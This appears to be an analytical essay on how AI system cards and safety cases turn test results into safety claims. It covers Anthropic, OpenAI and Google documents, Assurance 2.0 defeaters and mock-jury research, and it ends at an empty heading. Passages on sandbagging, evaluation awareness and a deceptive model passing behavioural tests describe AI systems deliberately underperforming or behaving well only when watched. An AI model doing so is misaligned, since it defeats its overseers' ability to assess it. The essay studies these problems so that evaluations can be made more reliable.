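# How AI system cards and safety cases present evaluation evidence, and whether they claim more than it supports

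## System cards, risk reports and safety cases, and how they are put together

AI developers publish a system card with a new model to report what the model can do, how they tested it and what safeguards surround it. Some developers call this a model card or a model report. A risk report comes out on its own schedule and covers all of a developer's current models. In it, the developer argues how large the overall risk is, given those models and their safeguards. A developer writes a safety case to show, step by step and with evidence, why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting.

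The same test result can appear in a system card, a risk report and a safety case. A system card can report the result with just a comment, but a safety case has to use it to support part of a conclusion, and the author must explain why it is strong enough to do so.

### Where the documents come from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that a trained model come with a short document giving its intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. Its worked examples were a classifier that detects smiles in photographs and another that scores online comments for toxicity. Today's system cards keep this form, but developers also use the results to declare how dangerous the model is and whether it can be released.

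Safety cases are older. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces them to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of a system as a whole. The best-known example is from offshore oil, where the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases, and British regulations of 1992 required operators to submit one for each installation. The nuclear and aviation industries also use them, as do makers of autonomous vehicles more recently. Although safety cases are widely used, the paper reports little empirical evidence on whether they work. It says that most practitioners view them favourably, but that critics think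 they create a false sense of assurance, a worry borne out by the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

### One card from front to back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is 319 pages long. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic provides Mythos 5 without those filters to a small number of vetted partners.

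| Part | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Front matter | 1–11 | Corrections, executive summary, contents list |
| Introduction | 12–14 | Training data, new safeguards, outside testers |
| RSP evaluations | 15–56 | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misalignment, with a risk determination for each |
| Cyber | 57–68 | Hacking ability and the filters against it |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 69–86 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
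| Agentic safety | 87–97 | Misuse and hijacking of the model when it acts through tools |
| Alignment assessment | 98–216 | Whether the model behaves as its makers intend |
| Model welfare | 217–250 | The model's apparent states and preferences |
| Capabilities | 251–306 | Benchmark scores |
| Appendix | 307–319 | Interview results, a blocklist |

Instead of an abstract, the June card has a two-page executive summary that follows the order of the chapters. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's previous most capable model, had both an abstract and a section on the release decision. The June card has no section of that name, though its pages on risk assessment include some of the same material.

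Anthropic's RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. In this chapter Anthropic puts its conclusions before the tests. The finding that misalignment risk is "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" is on page 16, the tests behind it start on page 98, and the discussion of whether those tests are reliable starts on page 181. That discussion is mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic does acknowledge the problem earlier, calling the rates of evaluation awareness "significant" in the executive summary and explaining on page 53 why they probably did not undermine the assessment. The material a reader needs to check that explanation comes well over a hundred pages later.

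The executive summary words the same finding differently. It calls the risk "low" and says that general release has opened new pathways to harm, but it omits the comparison with earlier models. This wording is hard to call flattering, since "low" is less reassuring than the other phrase.

Anthropic has two thresholds for biology. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. One with "CB-2" capabilities could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind. In the CB-1 evaluations, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on an image-based virology test, against a human expert average of 0.221. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers 0.80 notable. It also designed DNA that evaded at least one of the screening methods used for gene synthesis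 orders for 2 of 10 pathogens, which is below even the lower level of concern. Anthropic concludes from these results that CB-1 capabilities "remain strong". This conclusion makes little practical difference, because the company would have applied the CB-1 safeguards by default.

Anthropic weighs several pieces of evidence, rather than relying on a score, to judge whether Mythos 5 reaches CB-2. The strongest sign of danger came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of generalists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Anthropic cites the model's weak open-ended ideas and poor strategic judgement as evidence on the other side, and concedes that it could not check empirically whether the model's biological designs would work. It concludes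 that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

It is unclear how a reader could tell if that judgement were wrong. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, raised this problem about a later card built in the same way. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* agrees that the newer model falls short of CB-2, but calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic could answer that a judgement with published reasons is better than a fixed cutoff that everybody knows is arbitrary. That seems right, but outsiders who disagree with the judgement still have no way to test it.

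### From an index score to a sentence about risk

The determination on automated AI research shows most clearly how evaluation results become a written conclusion, because every step is published. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because research has been automated.

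Part of the evidence is the AECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 (95% interval 157.32 to 165.39). The best version of Mythos Preview had scored 158.91 (interval 156.19 to 162.84).

Anthropic compares the score with a straight line fitted to its leading models before Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is above the line by about as much as Mythos Preview was. If Mythos Preview's jump in April had been the start of a compounding acceleration, with each model helping to build a better one, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line in June. It wasn't, so Anthropic infers that progress has returned to its usual pace from a higher starting point. The executive summary shortens this argument to the statement that the model's capabilities are "on the expected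 trendline of improvement".

According to the body of the card, the trendline in that clause is the old one "shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". In April, Anthropic had described that jump as above the previous trend. It attributed the jump to causes other than AI-accelerated research, but held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. Two months later, Anthropic included the jump in the expected trend. This may be sound, since a one-off cause would produce one step up followed by ordinary progress. But the evidence for ordinary progress is a single new model whose interval overlaps heavily with that of the model before it. Someone who reads only the summary will also think the new model is on the trendline, while the caption under the plot describes both Mythos models as departing from it.

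The conclusion can still be true, and the index is not Anthropic's main evidence for it. The conclusion depends on the experience of Anthropic's staff, who had used Mythos 5 daily and did not find it close to replacing them. The card supports this with failures from a sample of 886 uses, including 41 cases in which the model presented an unverified guess as fact. Anthropic also cites internal measures of research speed, but has published only some of them, for competitive reasons.

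Earlier system cards used a set of research tasks to support rule-out claims, meaning claims that test results show a model lacks a dangerous capability. Mythos 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but one of these tasks. Anthropic retires the tasks appropriately, by reporting the results for comparison and stating that its determination no longer relies on them.

### How OpenAI and Google arrange theirs

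OpenAI's system cards have no fixed order. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 October, begins with training data and then covers everyday safety (harmful prompts, users under 18, images, attempts to trick the model, health and hallucinations) before alignment. The November card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol instead puts the assessment under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, right after an overview and a section on use inside the company, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which follows the card's section numbers. The assessment covers biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement, and then the safeguards.

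Google splits the material into two documents. For Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model, it published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He likes the split, but the long report frustrated him because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. The short card states that results from red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) "satisfied required launch thresholds", but it has little room to explain what the thresholds were.

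Anthropic also divides its material between a system card and a risk report. The executive summary of its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 now lists biology first among the catastrophic risks and misalignment last. It rates misalignment risk "low" and cites the company's August Risk Report. The card describes what changed with this model, but the argument about the level of risk is in the Risk Report.

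### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with its conclusion, a top claim that the system meets some safety objective. Sub-claims break this down into statements that evidence can support. The argument explains why the sub-claims, if true, together establish the top claim, and why the evidence is enough for each sub-claim. Buhl and colleagues add scope, the conditions under which all this holds, as a separate component. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in nearly the same words and requires the argument to be "defensible".

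Buhl and colleagues sketch what a case for a current model might look like, but do not claim it would be sufficient. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which they define as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The case supports this claim with an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. The sub-claims are that the model does not cross the red line set for each capability it would need to cause the harm. The evidence includes test reports, expert opinion on where the red lines belong, findings from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release as tools get better. The case covers public access through an online interface and includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools. Once improvements use up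 the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

No benchmark produces a figure like one in ten million, so a safety case has to argue for one from a set of scores. The format is useful because readers can see where the argument tries to do this. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until somebody shows otherwise. Showing that the developer followed its own policy isn't enough. If the case relies on the model staying below the policy's thresholds, it must also argue that a model below them is safe enough to release. A system card can be complete without that argument.

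Some passages in Anthropic's June card are close in form to a safety case. For each new pathway by which a misaligned model might do damage, Anthropic lists the mitigating factors and grades them "moderate" or "weak". *All the lab's AI safety plans*, an online comparison of company policies, quotes a passage from Anthropic's 2025 policy in which the company promised an "affirmative case" on misalignment for more capable models. Google DeepMind has written a safety case that outsiders have reviewed.

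OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. The paper argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so a case under them would support the claim that it is safe to continue training a model, but not the separate claim that it is safe to sell it.

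*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that a colleague other than the safety case's author must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team must answer it. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had "introduced". They had gone from a goal to a procedure in seven weeks. This is a good sign about the company's intentions, but an outsider can judge a safety case only by reading it.

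### Who writes them, who checks them, and what the law requires

In the model Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator acts on it. System cards mostly keep these roles within one company. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination. Anthropic ran most of the June tests itself. Outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, contributed others. In OpenAI's wording, an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* in 2025, gave the task to internal councils.

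The readers are customers, regulators, researchers, journalists and competitors. Few are likely to have time to read 319 pages, so the executive summary and digests like Mowshowitz's probably reach far more people than the test chapters do.

Some of this publishing is now required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as that report. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the wording of a card has legal as well as scientific importance.

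The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and name the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. This covers much of what a safety case contains, though the public may get only a summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

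OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May and named the Californian act and the European code as the rules it was meant to match. Under its terms, the framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases. None of the three regimes requires a safety case by that name.

### Narrative presentation, and four ways to overstate

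Turning several hundred results into a document that a person can follow requires choices: which result comes first, which one makes the headline, what a score is compared with, and what explanation connects the results into a single account. Narrative presentation refers to these choices, and the story of the shifted trendline is an example. The choices are legitimate, and without them a card would only be a table of results. They become a problem when the document overstates, meaning that its conclusion is broader or more confident than the evidence offered for it supports, which can happen even when the conclusion is true.

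A conclusion overstates its scope when it covers more than the tests did, such as another version of the model, other users or another setting. Anthropic's biology finding is about the finished Mythos 5, but the red-team exercises behind it used an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it did not compare the two versions directly, and says it expects them to be broadly similar. The finding therefore overstates its scope only if it is repeated without the footnote.

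A report can overstate confidence by basing a firm statement on a tentative result. The June executive summary describes METR's testing as "consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion on automated research. METR's own text, which Anthropic prints on pages 50 and 51, is much more tentative. METR ran 38 hard software tasks but could not use them to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it relied partly on information that Anthropic supplied. It thought the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and wanted more time and evidence to give a better answer. The phrase "consistent with" is accurate, but it could describe either strong or weak confirmation, and the summary doesn't specify which.

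Omission means leaving out a result, a comparison or a failed attempt that would have changed readers' conclusions. Mowshowitz accuses Google of something like this. He reads its report as comparing Argon with different older Gemini models depending on the measure, so that Argon always scores better. He finds the clearest case in the scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This is one reviewer's reading, and Google may have had other reasons for its choices. The example does show that omission is hard to catch, because the evidence for it lies outside the document.

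Placement is a fault when a document includes a qualification but puts it so far from the claim that most readers will see only the claim. This is the easiest of the four faults to commit in good faith, because a long document has to spread its material over many pages. The developer can always answer a complaint by citing the page where the qualification appears. In the June card, the words "on the expected trendline" are on page 3, and the plot showing the model above the line is on page 46.

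## When a test result supports a safety conclusion

If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the developer knows it can do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the testers may have picked the wrong tasks or prompted it badly, or the model may have held back. A developer who claims the model lacks the skill has to address the other explanations before a low score counts as evidence of safety.

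A low test score supports a safety conclusion only if the test is a good proxy for the real ability, the model performed as well as it could, and the result will hold under the conditions after release. The test itself establishes only the score, so the developer needs separate evidence for these three assumptions.

### From a low score to a safe release

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through these steps for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their template is an inability argument like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched, but it covers only cyber harm from a model without safeguards. They diagram it in a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Any extra assumption that a step needs goes in the diagram as a "side-claim".

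The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For known kinds of attack, the developer breaks this claim down into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, somebody without security expertise attacks critical national infrastructure, and the concern is that the model could make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Goemans and colleagues would make sure to test the easiest scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is more reasonable for people than for models, which often have uneven skills and can fail at a simple task while managing a difficult one.

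Nobody can test a model on a working power grid, so testers use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. These are easy to grade, but the developer needs experiments or expert opinion to establish their proxy validity, meaning how well they measure the ability to attack real infrastructure. The score also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search. Volunteers in a baseline study may not try as hard as a real attacker, though. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose exercises the model is bad at.

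The testers then have to show that the result reflects the most the model can do. This depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, number of attempts and training they use to bring out its abilities. The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. A novice will probably type questions into a chat window, while a skilled team might give the model a web browser, build software that lets it act on its own, and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of successful attacks. To conclude that the model can't help the skilled team, the testers should do all this too, and keep going until further effort brings little improvement.

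A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning is the main defence here too, since training a model on correct solutions should bring out an ability it has been hiding. It can fail if the examples don't suit the model or the training doesn't generalise to new problems. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That judgement is less reliable now, given the evaluation awareness Anthropic reported in June 2026, because a model that recognises a test has one of the abilities it would need to sandbag.

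The result also has to hold after release, when other people will build better tools for the model and some governments may fine-tune it on private collections of software flaws that the testers never saw. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for new techniques and setting thresholds low enough that a later improvement doesn't make the model dangerous, but they don't specify how low. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance, their template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline, which isn't possible if the company has published the model's weights. They admit that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and that a company would have strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

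Goemans and colleagues label two side-claims as assumptions without evidence. The first is that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways for testers to miss an ability. The second is that proxy tasks are adequate if the tasks themselves and their thresholds are adequate. Any system card that uses a low score to rule out an ability needs similar assumptions, whether or not they are stated.

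An inability argument also stops applying once a model has the dangerous skill. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model can be trusted not to use the skill.

### Would a dangerous model have scored any differently?

Even when every step has some evidence, a reader needs to know how strongly that evidence supports it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that evidence for a claim has to discriminate between the claim and its opposite, the counterclaim. The idea goes back to the wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good measured the weight of evidence as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, even a reassuring result doesn't support the claim.

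Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model would produce a reassuring result 90% of the time. A dangerous one would still produce it 50% of the time, because the testers' prompts are poor and often fail to bring out what it can do. The result comes back reassuring. The chance that the model is dangerous is now:

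(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.10 ÷ 0.82, or about 12%

If better elicitation cuts the 50% to 10%, the same sum gives 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 3%.

| Invented test | Reassuring result if safe | Reassuring result if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Weak elicitation | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 12% |
| Strong elicitation | 90% | 10% | 9 | 3% |

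A developer could report all three results in the same words, so a reader can tell them apart only if the developer also explains how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed.

Readers can also easily credit a test with confidence they already had. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing belief before and after the evidence for this reason. The weak test above should raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe only from 80% to 88%.

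Bloomfield and Rushby usually don't recommend putting exact probabilities on real evidence. They think most of the benefit comes from considering the probabilities and rating them "low", "medium" or "high". Their example is the method engineers use to judge whether software has passed its tests. Suppose the engineers validated this method extensively on the previous version of the software. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the requirements have changed. If they have, the old validation doesn't support using the method on the changed parts, because it would have come out the same whether or not the engineers can judge those parts correctly.

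Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5 in its biology exercises, which raises a similar question. But that version had no refusal training, which should have made dangerous help easier to get. The difference between versions is therefore a reason to ask about the evidence, but probably not to reject it.

### Why five agreeing results may count as one

Developers don't usually rely on a single test, and several weak results can together provide strong evidence. For example, five reassuring results might each be 90% likely from a safe model and 50% likely from a dangerous one. If they are independent, each multiplies the odds of danger by 0.50 ÷ 0.90. All five together reduce the odds from 0.25 (one to four) to about 0.013, so the chance of danger falls from 20% to about 1.3%.

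Now suppose the testers used the same poor prompts in all five tests. If the prompts fail to bring out the ability once, they will fail every time, so the other four tests add no evidence and the chance of danger may stay near 12%. That is about nine times the figure for independent tests, but the table of results would look the same in both cases.

Barrett and colleagues give a general rule, taken from later work on Assurance 2.0. A second piece of evidence adds the most support for a claim when we would expect to see it if the claim were true, but the first piece gives us little reason to expect it. They apply this to detecting new cyberattacks, where a company might watch criminal chat groups and also receive reports from other companies' security teams. The two sources are more useful together if each tends to pick up attacks that the other misses.

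The number of reassuring results in a system card matters less than whether a single source of error could have produced them all. Evaluation awareness is an obvious possibility, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass any number of behavioural tests.

In 2025, a critic asked of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as a whole: wouldn't Anthropic have observed the same things if the model were deceptive and misaligned? A company that released such a model by honest mistake might publish a very similar card. The critic also worried that if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the released model will pass whether or not it is safe, and the likelihood ratio will move towards 1.

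Members of the assessment team replied that they had not pushed the model hard towards passing. They had also tested earlier models and early snapshots of this one, and thought that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up in at least one of these tests. This is the right kind of answer because it identifies something that should have looked different if the model were dangerous. Its strength depends on how often a deceptive model would slip up, which is hard to estimate.

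They also said that the alignment assessment was never meant to be a safety case. They thought the model was safe to release because it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That answers the critic only if the capability tests can rule out that level of capability, so everything in the cyber template about proxies and elicitation applies to those tests.

### Defeaters, residual doubts and counter-cases

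Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases and deciding how much confidence to place in them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes it as three perspectives on a case. The positive perspective is the argument for safety. The negative perspective is a search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step of the argument if true. The residual perspective covers the remaining doubts, which somebody has to accept before the case is complete.

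Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a user getting the model to carry out an attack that the developer had ruled out. An undermining defeater is a problem with the evidence itself, such as a grading program that marks correct solutions wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For instance, the model may have failed the hacking puzzles, but the puzzles may not resemble real attacks.

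When someone raises a defeater, the developer can refute it or address it by changing the system or the argument. Until then, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. A minor doubt can stay in the case as a residual doubt if somebody examines the risk and accepts it. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when its authors have considered every doubt they could find and no credible one remains that would change the decision. This standard is lower than certainty, but it still requires the authors to look for doubts.

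Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that a claim must be true if the statements supporting it are true. A developer who splits cyber risk into five scenarios must then also claim that there are no others, which gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

A counter-case, which is a safety case for the conclusion that the system is unsafe, goes further. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) suggests writing one to find sources of doubt. For the hacking template, someone writing a counter-case would argue that the model can raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, and would list the evidence that ought to exist if this were true. If the developer's tests could never have produced that evidence, its absence does very little to support the safety conclusion. This reasoning applies the likelihood-ratio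 test again, without assigning probabilities.

Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because a developer's staff write them to show that the system is safe and tend to find what they are looking for. Barrett and colleagues accept this bias and compare the staff to a defence lawyer, whose bias does no harm as long as a prosecutor has the opposite one. They recommend that people inside the company challenge the safety case first, and then people outside it. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

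Comparing current practice to a courtroom seems too generous. Courts have rules about what each side must disclose, but an outside reviewer of an AI model mostly sees what the company chooses to share.

### What happened when researchers put numbers on the cyber template

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the small part of the template that covers new kinds of attack. They filled it in with a claim that the company could detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The claim depends on seven conditions. Three are judgements, one for each stage, that the evidence supports the time allowed. Three are assumptions about that evidence, such as that a rehearsal of the shutdown resembles a real emergency. The last is that the company moves from one stage to the next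 without delay.

Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven elements. With 95% confidence in each, multiplying the seven figures gives only about 70%. They also tried hypothetical values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave an overall confidence of 17%, while a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. These calculations covered only one fragment of a much larger case.

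These figures don't show that the template's conclusion is probably false, or even that 0.17 is the right level of confidence in this part of it. The inputs were made up, and the multiplication treats the elements as independent when several of them might depend on the same staff and budget. The method also penalises thoroughness, because writing down one more uncertain assumption always lowers the score. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, but these bring back the subjectivity the numbers were supposed to reduce. Barrett and colleagues agree with them that the totals are useful for comparing versions of an argument but shouldn't be trusted as absolute values.

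In the same example, refuting the doubt about slow detection raised overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the doubt about whether managers would shut the model down raised it only to 0.20. With these inputs, a team short of time would learn more by working on detection.

Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the template's eight defeaters were to hold. Lacking human experts, they used 50 simulated ones, all copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini playing different roles. The estimates for seven defeaters were between 62% and 73%, and the estimate for the eighth, a scheming model that gets past fine-tuning, was 19%. The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the exercise, which they count in its favour. But fifty copies of one model share its mistakes, just as the five tests shared the same bad prompts, so getting similar estimates again shows that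 the procedure is repeatable but is little evidence that the estimates are right.

Safety case practitioners are mostly sceptical of such numbers. In interviews by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, reported by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. A simpler approach is to count resolved defeaters, so a case scores 6|8 if six of its eight defeaters are resolved. This avoids false precision, but nobody can say how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and the two unresolved ones may be the ones that matter. Outside reviewers have since applied Assurance 2.0 to a real safety case from Google DeepMind.

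### The argument over rough safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue from a safety engineering perspective that much of the recent work on AI safety cases copies the name and the diagrams but drops most of the method. Researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their record in aviation and nuclear power. That record isn't a reason to trust the AI version if it leaves out what engineers in those industries do.

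Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that the AI templates mostly argue from tests at the end of development, in which the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. In the older industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its designers made over years, and testing is just one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made.

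The problem of shared flaws strengthens this complaint. Suppose a developer removed material on biological weapons from the training data and kept good records of the removal. That would be a separate reason to expect the model to lack the knowledge, and it wouldn't depend on test prompts, but another test of the finished model might fail in the same way as the others.

But design evidence is weaker for AI than for an engine. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that engineers build traditional systems to a precise specification, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. The developers often have no fixed standard of correct behaviour to test against, so they use comparisons such as "no worse than the existing system". This makes the safety argument more statistical and less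 deductive, whatever notation it is written in. Feakins and colleagues concede some of this. They expect many quantitative methods from engineering to work poorly for AI, and they credit the existing work with rigorous testing methods.

They also found that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without an argument connecting the two. The evidence concerns monitoring and emergency plans, but being able to notice an attack quickly doesn't show that there is no risk of one. Writing out the missing argument would have exposed this gap. The version by Barrett and colleagues includes an illustrative argument. It depends on the assumption that because no new kind of attack has so far cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, none that uses AI will either, and few people would be comfortable relying on that.

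In fairness to Goemans and colleagues, they offered the template as a proof of concept and said that some of its claims could turn out to be false. They also point out that developers already rely on inability arguments, often without spelling them out. A rough argument is easier to criticise once it is written down. Feakins and colleagues, for example, could cite the faulty claim by its number.

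The defence works well for a draft that researchers circulate to find its faults, but less well when a company uses the same kind of document to approve a release, because executives may be reassured by the structure without checking the steps. Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative, with controls on biological weapons and deceptive models at each stage from development to monitoring after release. They too based their work on published research rather than a real release decision, so neither side has shown that its method would stop a dangerous model.

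We also can't determine from theory alone how often real documents fail the test. Theory can identify a missing step, and invented numbers can show how much the step might matter. But we need evidence from the published documents, and from what happened to the models afterwards, to find out how many developers omit such steps and whether their conclusions would still hold with the steps included.

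## Experiments on how readers judge evidence told as a coherent story

A developer can report every result accurately and still influence readers' conclusions by how it orders the results and connects them into a story. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with mock juries, and medical researchers have studied it with summaries of drug trials. The most useful experiments give two groups the same evidence in different forms, so any difference in their conclusions must come from the presentation or from chance.

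### One murder trial in two orders

*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) proposed that jurors build a story about what happened and choose the verdict that fits it best, rather than adding up the evidence piece by piece. In earlier interviews, people who reached different verdicts had told different stories about the crime, although they understood the legal definitions in much the same way. In a memory test, people were more likely to say a sentence had been in the trial evidence if it fitted the story behind their own verdict, even when it had not been there. But people who chose a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it would have produced the same results.

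To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie varied how easy each side's story was to construct. They had 130 college students listen to a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for each side and the prosecution always first. Each side's sentences followed either the order of the events (story order) or the order in which witnesses had testified (witness order). The students then chose between murder and not guilty. These are the shares who chose guilty:

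| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same 100 sentences. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only 32 or 33 students, so the true gap could be about 20 points larger or smaller than the measured 47 points (78% versus 31%). A gap that large is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

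Conviction rates were close, at 59% and 63%, when both sides presented their evidence in the same kind of order. Coherence mattered most when only one side's evidence was arranged as a story. A system card resembles this second case, because the developer arranges the evidence around its own conclusion, and a critic has to assemble the opposing story from scattered pages and outside sources.

Students who heard both sides in story order were also more confident in their verdicts than the other students, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and it does not fit well with their theory, under which two good stories should leave a juror less sure. Perhaps the students found the evidence easier to follow and took this as a sign that they were right. If so, even a fair and well-organised document could make its readers too confident.

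A summary at the start may have a similar effect to a good order. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) describes an unpublished experiment in which the opening statement introduced either the prosecution's story or the defence's. The conviction rate was 75% with the prosecution's story and 40% with the defence's. The reported test statistic is exactly what 15 convictions out of 20 and 8 out of 20 would give, so the study probably had about 40 participants. It is decent evidence that opening statements matter, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of their effect.

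### Whether the first or the last word counts for more

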